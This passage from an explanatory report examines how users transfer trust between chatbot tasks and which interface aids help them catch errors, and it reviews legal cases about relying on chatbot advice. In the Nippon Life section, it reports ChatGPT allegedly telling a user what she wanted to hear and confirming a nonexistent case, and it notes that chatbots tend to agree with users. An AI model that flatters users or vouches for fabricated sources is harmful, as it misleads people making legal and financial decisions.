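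*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came closer to studying how people use one assistant for different things. Each of 240 American adults did three tasks with the same simulated AI: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. They randomized the task order.

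Each task had ten questions. For each one, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. Before each task and after every question, they estimated the chance that the AI would answer the next question correctly.

The researchers had predicted that people would carry their beliefs about the AI's accuracy into the next task instead of starting afresh, and the prediction held. For every 10 points by which a person's estimate was higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. (A summary in the paper words the hypothesis the other way round, as "unrelated", and therefore lists it as not supported. The finding is the same.)

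It is less clear how much of this is trust transfer, because people who think well of machines will give high estimates on every task, which produces the same correlation even if nothing carries over. These differences between people were large. Each additional point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation went with a first estimate 8.4 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues controlled for stable differences between people, the carryover fell to 0.4 points for every 10, which could be chance. But each person changed tasks only twice, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

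The random order of the tasks allows a better test, because a person's general attitude can't determine which task they did first. For every 10 points more accurate the AI had actually been on the previous task, people's first estimate on the next was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just seen it get 90 percent right would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30 percent right. This is good evidence that trust transfers, but only a little. However, the accurate task was always the one with pictures and the inaccurate one was always grammar, so some other difference between those tasks might have contributed.

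People with higher estimates were also more likely to let the AI answer. A 10-point higher estimate raised the odds by about a fifth, so a transfer of 5 points would raise them by about a tenth.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete fresh start as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The same system answered all the questions, and a system that is poor at one thing will often be poor at others. Some carryover is therefore reasonable when people don't know how good a system is overall. They need to judge how much performance on one task reveals about performance on another. For current chatbots, it may reveal very little, as in the invented calculation about emails.

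People were also slow to correct a mistaken expectation once they had started the new task. To measure this, the researchers compared their revisions with what probability theory recommends. If a person believes the AI is right with probability *m* and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen *n* answers, one more answer should change it by

(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + 1)

where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who believes in 90 percent accuracy as firmly as if they had seen ten answers should lower their estimate by 0.9/11, or about 8 points, after one wrong answer. On average, participants moved only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would be 4 points.

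Unlike the participants, who found out after every question whether the AI had been right, Carol won't find out whether the answer about her pension is right until after she has acted on it, and she may never find out. Whatever trust she had when she asked is therefore likely to remain.

### Distrust carries over too

A bad experience on one subject can also lower people's trust on another, as it did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. In the data that Vafa and colleagues collected, wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. Their model predicted a 46 percent chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. When a language model got an easy question wrong, people tended to doubt it on harder ones, but a right answer to an easy question barely changed their view of how it would do on those.

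Distrust can even spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite Richardson and others (2024), who found that an algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also cite Manoli and others (2025), who found that people became more distrustful of AI systems in general after one AI behaved harmfully in a simulation. The same happened with humans, but less strongly.

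Suppose the chatbot had once sent Carol to catch a train that didn't exist. She might then doubt it when it correctly told her the two-month limit for returning a deposit, and pay somebody to confirm a rule that is on dozens of official pages. Its mistake about the train would be poor evidence of its reliability on deposits, just as its good emails are poor evidence of its reliability on pensions.

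A user soon notices if a chatbot gave her the wrong train time, but a mistake about her pension may not show up for years. The experience she carries over to subjects like pensions will therefore come mostly from subjects where mistakes are easy to see or hardly matter, and it is partly luck whether that experience makes her too trusting or too suspicious.

### When a better model gives worse results

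If people choose what to ask a chatbot according to what they think it can do, a more capable model can give them a larger share of wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the ordinary calculus that people learn first.

Suppose a user has ten questions of each of three kinds, including arithmetic. She tries the first model, sees that it is good only at arithmetic, and asks it only the ten arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. She tries the second and sees it solve some advanced problems. She assumes that anyone who can solve those can solve easier ones, so she asks it all thirty questions, and it gets twenty right and ten wrong. That is twice as many right answers as the first model gave her, so she may still be better off if mistakes do little harm. If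 a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, she would have done better with the first model.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared what people would expect of each model, having seen one of its answers, with how it did on another question. The score for a single question is

*y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. High belief earns credit when the model is right, and low belief earns credit when it is wrong. The number α determines how much the wrong answers count. At α = 1 they count the same as right ones, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50 percent sure of it. At α = 99 they count 99 times as much, which suits a user who needs to be 99 percent sure. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them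 to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models tested when the penalty for mistakes was small, and lowest when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

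But the reversal is slight. At the 99 percent level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it, on average, about a 62 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure is about 61 percent. The beliefs were also predicted by the researchers' small language model rather than reported by people, and each score came from only 500 pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance. All eight models are also now old. The figures are better evidence that people can't anticipate where a model will fail, whether it is strong or weak, than that stronger models are worse in this respect.

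### Carol's pension decision

Suppose the penalty for withdrawing early is 30 percent, so Carol would lose €3,000 if she took out €10,000 because of a wrong answer. An independent adviser would charge €300 to check the answer first. By the rule that she should check whenever the expected loss is greater than the fee, she should pay the adviser if she thinks the chatbot is more than 10 percent likely to be wrong.

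| Chance that the answer is wrong | Expected loss | Pay the adviser €300? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (all forty answers counted as right) | €71 | No |
| 10% | €300 | Makes no difference |
| 14% (only five checked answers counted) | €429 | Yes |
| 25% (assumed true rate for pension questions) | €750 | Yes |

Carol can apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong decision if she uses the chatbot's error rate on emails and travel for a pension question. She then puts the chance of an error at 1 in 42, or 2.4 percent, and the expected loss at €71, so she sends the form without consulting anyone. If the chatbot gets about a quarter of pension questions like hers wrong, the expected loss is €750, and she should have paid the adviser.

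That is complete transfer, and the experiments suggest that people transfer much less. Suppose Carol would expect the chatbot to be right about pensions 75 percent of the time if she thought it was right about emails and travel 75 percent of the time. She actually thinks it is right about emails and travel about 98 percent of the time, 23 points more. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry over 3 to 4 points of every 10, so she would expect it to be right about pensions 82 to 85 percent of the time. Her expected loss would be between about €460 and €550, and she would still pay the adviser. She would skip the check only if she carried over at least about two-thirds of the difference.

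A small transfer of trust can still change a closer decision. If the penalty were €1,500, the true expected loss would be €375, and the adviser would be worth the fee. But with her expectation raised to between 82 and 85 percent, Carol would estimate the loss at €275 or less and send the form without the adviser.

She could also skip the check without any trust carrying over from the emails, if she was as trusting from the start as the undergraduates in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Reminding her that emails and pensions are different would not help then, because the emails were not why she trusted the answer.

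### Whether people are warier about law and money

Trust carried over from travel answers to pension answers would do little harm if people automatically read the pension answers more critically. The students Seymour and colleagues interviewed commonly said they would check an answer with real consequences before acting on it. But this was only a stated intention, and the tasks they were given had few consequences.

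Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that directly tests whether trust carries over from one subject to another. Researchers who study medical answers, for instance, typically ask only medical questions. Without a comparison to a subject where less is at stake, they can't tell whether any care participants take is due to the subject. The experiment with the consultants did compare tasks that AI handled well with tasks it handled badly, but it measured the quality of their work and how far they relied on the AI, not whether they doubted it.

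The other experiments leave the same gap. Biswas and colleagues varied the task, but none involved law or money, and participants could lose only a small bonus. Vafa and colleagues included questions about law and business, but their participants were predicting how well a model would do and had no decision of their own to make.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared two fields. They had 166 people watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan, sometimes with help from an AI, and combined the results with earlier data from 157 people who had received academic advice. Mistakes by the human expert lowered people's opinion of that expert in both fields, and the size of the effect did not differ systematically between them. But different people took part in each field, so the comparison could not test whether a person's trust carries over from one to the other. Participants also mainly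 judged the human expert, and the AI gave correct help in both fields.

Kim and colleagues also cite a comparison of healthcare, finance and law by Ploug and others, who found that the qualities people look for before trusting an AI vary in importance between fields. This finding doesn't establish whether people would be more suspicious of a false sentence about a pension than of one about a train. Answering that would require an experiment that shows both sentences to the same people.

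## What helps users notice errors

If Carol doesn't become more careful on her own when she switches from asking about travel to asking about her pension, something on the screen might help. Many chatbots already display a warning that they can make mistakes, and researchers have tested several other kinds of help. Some make people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong, while others help people tell the two apart. A study can't distinguish between these effects if it counts only the wrong answers people accept.

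Before the warning, Carol accepted 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. Suppose she reads it and now accepts 70 percent of right answers and 53 percent of wrong ones. Her sensitivity, or how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is still 0.44, so she has only become more suspicious. If one answer in ten is wrong, her share of correct decisions falls from 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 83 percent to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 68 percent. Out of 100 answers, she accepts about 3 fewer wrong ones but rejects 18 more right ones. If the warning had instead raised her sensitivity to 2, she could have kept accepting 90 percent of right answers while accepting only 24 percent of wrong ones, and 89 percent of her decisions would have been correct.

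A warning with these effects can still be worthwhile, but only if acting on a wrong answer costs at least about seven times as much as rejecting a right one. If each answer concerned a €1,200 deposit, and Carol spent an hour, valued at €20, checking each right answer she rejected, the warning would waste €360 of her time but save her more than €3,000 in losses. For emails, the warning would do her more harm than good.

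The result also depends on how many answers are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct decisions without the warning | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 68% |
| 30% | 69% | 63% |
| 50% | 55% | 58% |

In experiments, researchers usually make about half of the chatbot's answers wrong so that they have enough errors to study. Such an experiment could find that a warning improves people's decisions, even if the same warning would lead to worse decisions with a chatbot that is usually right.

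### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning on 186 medical students. Each student read three case descriptions, each written to make two diagnoses plausible, and chose a diagnosis for each case. The students then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their minds. Those who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't.

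The paper's title claims more than the trial can show. The students mostly ignored ChatGPT's advice, so there was little influence for a warning to reduce. The data are compatible with a warning halving the odds that a student changes a diagnosis, or more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial measured whether students took advice rather than whether they noticed errors.

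Spearing and others (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people saw misinformation it had generated. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, this lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims on their reasoning. Carol could likewise agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe that her landlord has 14 days.

Court cases also provide some informal evidence that people can know chatbots invent material and still fail to notice it. By May 2026, a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. Many of the people who filed the invented material had presumably heard of the problem.

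Even long training may not be enough to help users notice a chatbot's errors. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received chatbot suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

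Advertising can also weaken a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organizations that post disclaimers often promote the same systems as reliable. In one American case, the company DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 for advertising its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Disclaimers and hints

The best result for a disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which compared three kinds of help in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

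One group got plain advice. A second got the same advice with a closing reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might lack information about their situation. A third got a version that marked words the model had given a low probability in pink or red. The fourth got the reasoning but had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice contradicted their first answer. The sensitivity figures come from applying the usual formula to the published percentages.

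| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Reasoning only | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three kinds of help reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also reducing how often they followed right advice. Bo and colleagues judge success mainly by dividing the percentage of right advice people followed by the percentage of wrong advice they followed, and only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly. The ratio can rise through suspicion alone, as Carol's would from 1.1 to 1.3 after her warning, although her sensitivity didn't change. Suspicion alone can't explain the disclaimer's result, because people followed right advice at least as often as before.

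The result is still fragile, because the difference was only just significant, among many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. On those questions, the version without a final answer had almost exactly the same effect as Carol's imaginary warning. The share of people who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 percent, and the share who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85 to 57 percent, so sensitivity was about 0.3 with or without the final answer.

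Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms. Their participants saw it four times, while Carol would have seen it under forty answers that gave her no reason to complain before she asked about her deposit.

### Highlighting uncertain passages

Highlighting the parts of an answer that may be wrong ought to help more than a disclaimer, since users can see which words to check. Spatharioti and others (2025) tried highlighting with people who were using a language model to choose a car. Blanchard and colleagues include it among the cues that have changed people's behavior, but they doubt that many organizations would mark the unreliable parts of their own chatbot's answers.

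A newer experiment had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Everyone could open links and search the web.

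Highlighting individual words made people agree with the chatbot more often, 73 percent of the time versus 67 percent for plain answers. Agreement rose from about 83 to 89 percent when the chatbot was right and from about 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong, so the highlighting mainly made people more accepting. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. A highlighted word also isn't necessarily a doubtful fact, since its probability depends partly on wording.

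People who saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step clicked a link for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent among people who saw plain answers, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help, but both groups were about 65 percent accurate. Another group, which saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, was 62 percent accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

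The researchers chose not to select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures, and such figures often understate the uncertainty. Better figures might have helped more, but not with errors that a chatbot repeats every time.

### Wording that admits doubt

A chatbot's answers can also include expressions of uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw Microsoft Copilot's answers to the questions, collected in July 2023, four of which were wrong. Half of the answers shown to one of these groups began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal version, like "It's not clear, but it seems".

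| Group | Agreed with Copilot's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 75% | 73% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 78% | 68% |

The first-person hedge significantly improved people's accuracy. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People without Copilot did best, but only because Copilot was wrong so often. On questions it got wrong, people who saw its answers without a hedge were correct 33 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people without Copilot. On questions it got right, the figures were 88.5 percent and 78 percent. At these rates, if only one in ten of Copilot's answers had been wrong, people who saw answers without a hedge would have been correct 83 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for people without Copilot.

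The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so people could not use a hedge to tell which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people accepted 92 percent of right answers without a hedge and 89 percent with one. For wrong answers, the figures were 56 and 48 percent. Hedges therefore made people more cautious but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity stayed at about 1.3). The group may have done better than the plain group because occasional doubts made people more careful with all answers. They avoided wrong answers 44 percent of the time even without a hedge, compared with 33 percent in the plain group. They also reported searching the web more often for hedged answers than for others (34 percent against 23).

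A hedge should help more when it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong, as Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis of matched explanations suggests. Hedging everything would be a mistake because, judging by the figures for the impersonal hedge, if one answer in ten were wrong, people would be correct 80 percent of the time on hedged answers and 89 percent on unhedged ones.

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent when it began "I'm completely sure it's". The first phrase had a much weaker effect in the medical experiment, partly because the two experiments measured different things. Trivia players chose between using the answer and looking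 it up, whereas medical participants could look it up and then agree with it.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make a chatbot's wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it gave clickable sources.

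Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them identify errors. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which most of the other kinds of help failed to do.

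People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. These contradictions occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions might explain the difference. Users also cannot count on a wrong answer to contradict itself, since Carol's answer about the 14 days does not.

Sources probably help because they make checking quicker. Suppose Carol checks an answer whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of checking. If she counts all forty earlier answers as right, she puts the chance of an error at 1 in 42, so an hour's research at €20 is worthwhile only if more than €840 is at stake. A link to the relevant page might cut the work to five minutes, or €1.67, which lowers the threshold to €70. She would then check more often, even though she trusts the chatbot just as much. It is not enough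 for the correct information to be available somewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

An explanation can also make an answer easier to check if following the explanation is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and others (2023) had people solve mazes with AI advice and found that explanations can reduce overreliance on it. But an explanation of why landlords have a 14-day deadline can be easy to follow and still describe the wrong country's law.

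The benefit disappears if people treat the link itself as proof. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had used the linked pages for roughly two-thirds of the questions but had clicked a link for only about a third. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

A user who opens the cited page may still miss the error. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines by Liu and others, who found many inaccurate citations and many statements that the cited source did not support. A chatbot might tell Carol that she can withdraw from her pension without a penalty, then link to the real rules. The page comes from the right provider and discusses early withdrawal, so a glance will reassure her. She will find the mistake only if she reads as far as the ten-year condition and compares it with her own seven years. If a link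 leads to the neighboring government's page on deposits, a glance will reassure her there too, because the page gives the same 14 days as the chatbot.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

A warning could name the kinds of questions a system often gets wrong. Cabrera and others (2023) gave people such descriptions in three fields. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people became better at detecting errors and relied on the AI more appropriately.

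An invented example shows why a warning about a specific topic could work better than a general one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 answers about local rules. A notice tells Carol to be careful with local rules, so she treats those 20 answers as she would after a general warning and the other 80 as she did before any warning. She now accepts about 6 wrong answers, down from 8 with no warning. She also rejects 2 or 3 more right answers than she did with no warning, whereas a general warning would make her reject 18 more. Her share of correct decisions stays at 83 percent, and she is no better at judging any single answer.

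For legal and financial questions, some of these descriptions would be easy to write. The tests by Which? suggest that a British user should watch for American rules and last year's tax rates. A notice about rules from other countries might have made Carol wonder where the 14 days came from. But somebody has to find the weak spots first and check again whenever the developer changes the model. An incomplete list could also make users too confident about anything it omits.

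### Being made to think first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept advice, for example by delaying it or withholding a direct recommendation. Buçinca and others (2021) tested such designs with AI suggestions about nutrition and found that they can reduce overreliance.

Bo and colleagues note that their procedure was a kind of cognitive forcing, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. People given plain advice still followed it in 56 percent of the cases where it was wrong and contradicted their first answer. They might have followed it more often if they hadn't answered first, but the experiment did not test this.

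Thinking first helps most when people can work out the answer, and Bo and colleagues chose reasoning problems over questions of fact. If Carol had to compare her seven years with the ten-year rule before reading the chatbot's conclusion, she would probably see that she doesn't qualify. But she has no way to work out the deadline for returning a deposit, so a link to her own country's rules would help her more than time to think.

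### What caution costs

Most of this help takes users extra time. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who got only the reasoning spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice as people who got plain advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimates. Highlighting also slowed people down. The disclaimer took hardly any extra time and had the best result, so spending more time on an answer doesn't necessarily improve judgment.

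Users also tend to dislike being made cautious. All three kinds of help led people to rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. In the medical experiment, the hedge that most improved people's accuracy also made them less willing to use the system (2.9 on a five-point scale, versus 3.25 for plain answers). One participant called it "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. A company that chose its chatbot's style by customer ratings would drop this hedge. Scoring that rewards abstention may be hard to sell for much the same reason.

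People's own confidence also doesn't show whether the help is working. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they made the right choice. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step were less sure of their own answers, but no less accurate, than people who saw none.

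Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments. The hedging results come from Copilot answers from 2023. Villavicencio and colleagues borrowed many of their measures from that experiment, but still used GPT-4o mini in 2026. They tested displays of uncertainty rather than hedged wording, so their study is not a replication. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on hedges or sources with a leading chatbot of 2026. People may well react to a hedge or a link the same way, but if newer chatbots are wrong less often, help that only makes people suspicious will lead them to reject more good answers for each error it prevents.

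## When it is reasonable to rely on a chatbot's advice

Carol can't check everything a chatbot tells her, so she will sometimes act on an answer she hasn't verified. That is reasonable if a careful person in her position, knowing only what she knew at the time, would have done the same, whether or not the answer was right. Suppose she sends the pension form without consulting anyone, with €3,000 at stake, and the chatbot happens to be right. Researchers would call her reliance appropriate because she accepted a correct answer, but it was still careless. If the chatbot had been wrong and the independent adviser she paid had made the same mistake, she would have lost the €3,000 despite taking reasonable care.

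A careful person doesn't check every answer, but she does check when the expected loss from relying on it is greater than the time and money checking would take. She doesn't assume that a chatbot is as reliable on law as it was at writing emails. She also considers the source of the answer and whether it contradicts information she already has. Courts and tribunals have begun to hear disputes in which these points matter.

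### An airline's answer about its own fares

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree.

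Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. Even if the statement was wrong, he could not win unless it was reasonable to believe it.

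Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

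By the rule of expected loss, Moffatt should have followed the link. Reading the page would have taken perhaps a minute, worth 50 cents to someone who values an hour at C$30. With C$650 at stake, checking was worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot was wrong exceeded about 1 in 1,300. But the rule is for users trying to avoid a loss, and Rivers had to decide who should bear one that had already happened. Customers have little reason to suspect that an airline will misstate its own policy, and the airline can fix the answer for all of them with one correction.

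Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so its influence elsewhere depends on how persuasive other judges find it. The chatbot may not have hallucinated. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the wrong answer in advance. Rivers's reasoning would apply whether the chatbot generated the answer or an employee wrote it.

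The reasoning applies less well to a general chatbot. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares, the airline would not have told him anything, and its website would have been the obvious place to check. If Carol got a wrong answer about early withdrawal from her pension provider's chatbot, she would have a better claim for compensation than if she had asked ChatGPT, though the provider's chatbot isn't necessarily more accurate.

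### A settled claim and a welcome answer

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the user allegedly had the correct answer from her lawyer before she consulted ChatGPT. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). The account of the user's conversations comes from the insurer's complaint. She is not a party to the case, and no court has yet ruled on whether the account is true.

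The claimant received disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy until Nippon Life ended them in November 2021. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment and gave up all further claims, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that errors and omissions had led to the settlement and that she wanted to challenge it. He denied the errors, reminded her that she had signed a release, and explained that the case could not be reopened.

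According to the complaint, the claimant uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted (manipulated into doubting her own judgment). ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, allegedly drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason to reopen the lawsuit. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that lawsuit.

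Accounts differ on how many documents she filed. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* mentions 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena, but these cover only the first lawsuit. The National Law Review counts at least 44 filings, and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) counts more than 60. The complaint's lists total 87 filings after the original motion to reopen, with a document that appears in two lists counted once. Nippon Life says the dispute has cost it about $300,000. It is seeking that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages.

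One filing cited a case called *Carr v. Gateway*, with a volume and page number. Nippon Life found only unrelated cases there, on matters such as unpaid overtime. When the company asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with the case, ChatGPT said yes and summarized it. A user who checked the citation by asking the chatbot would therefore have been reassured.

If the insurer's account is accurate, the claimant's mistake was different from Carol's. Carol had no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's, but the claimant had one in writing, with reasons. She also allegedly asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's behavior, not about whether the law allowed her to reopen the case. Even if he had been manipulating her, he could still have been right about the release. This suggests that she preferred a welcome answer to a correct one, and welcome answers are easy to get from chatbots because they tend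 to agree with their users.

She had some reason to want a second opinion. Her lawyer had an interest in denying the mistakes she accused him of, and lay people find it hard to choose between two advisers who both sound informed. A careful person might have asked another lawyer, or at least asked ChatGPT the legal question and looked up the rule it relied on. But in February 2025 the judge, who had no such interest, gave her an answer in his decision. At least 57 of the 87 filings came after it. Failing to recognize an error may explain the first motion, but it explains those later filings less convincingly, at least where they repeated claims she had already given up.

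OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person, has no legal knowledge and does not practice law. OpenAI also says that the claimant had a right to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It says the judge in her own lawsuits had to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. Kalish reports that OpenAI also claims ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help somebody abuse the legal process.

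Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It alleges that OpenAI showed the necessary intent by how it trained the model, and knew of the claimant's conversations because it monitors chats. Kalish notes that the insurer relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services seems a more obvious fit. The court could therefore decide that part of the case without considering whether the claimant's reliance was reasonable. The lawsuit was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

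### Lawyers and litigants who filed invented cases

Some lawyers have relied on false chatbot output, though they should be better protected than Carol or the claimant because they know the law and how to look it up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) mentions a similar ruling eight days earlier, about a person who had no lawyer. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around the first well-known incident to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

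The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other hallucinated material. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 1,455 in a version from May 2026. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor. More people now use AI for legal work and judges know what to look for, so the growth doesn't show that AI users have become less careful. The count leaves out invented citations that no court noticed, and Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the full number of fake citations must be larger.

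Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that people without lawyers were responsible for 60 percent of the American cases. Lawyers presumably account for most of the rest, so professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a false statement. But these shares don't show how much it helps, because nobody seems to know how many documents each group wrote with AI. Suppose courts caught 60 self-represented people and 40 lawyers. If each group had filed 50,000 such documents, the lawyers' rate would be two-thirds of the other group's. If the lawyers had filed 90,000 and the others 10,000, it would be less than a tenth.

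LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 errors by type. Citations of nonexistent cases made up 53 percent, false quotations 20 percent, and wrong descriptions of real cases 26 percent. Anyone can look up a case to see whether it exists, and search the text of a decision for a quotation. Nearly three-quarters of these errors could therefore be found without legal training, although the share may be lower among errors that courts missed. Legal training matters more for the wrong descriptions, because a reader has to understand what the judge decided.

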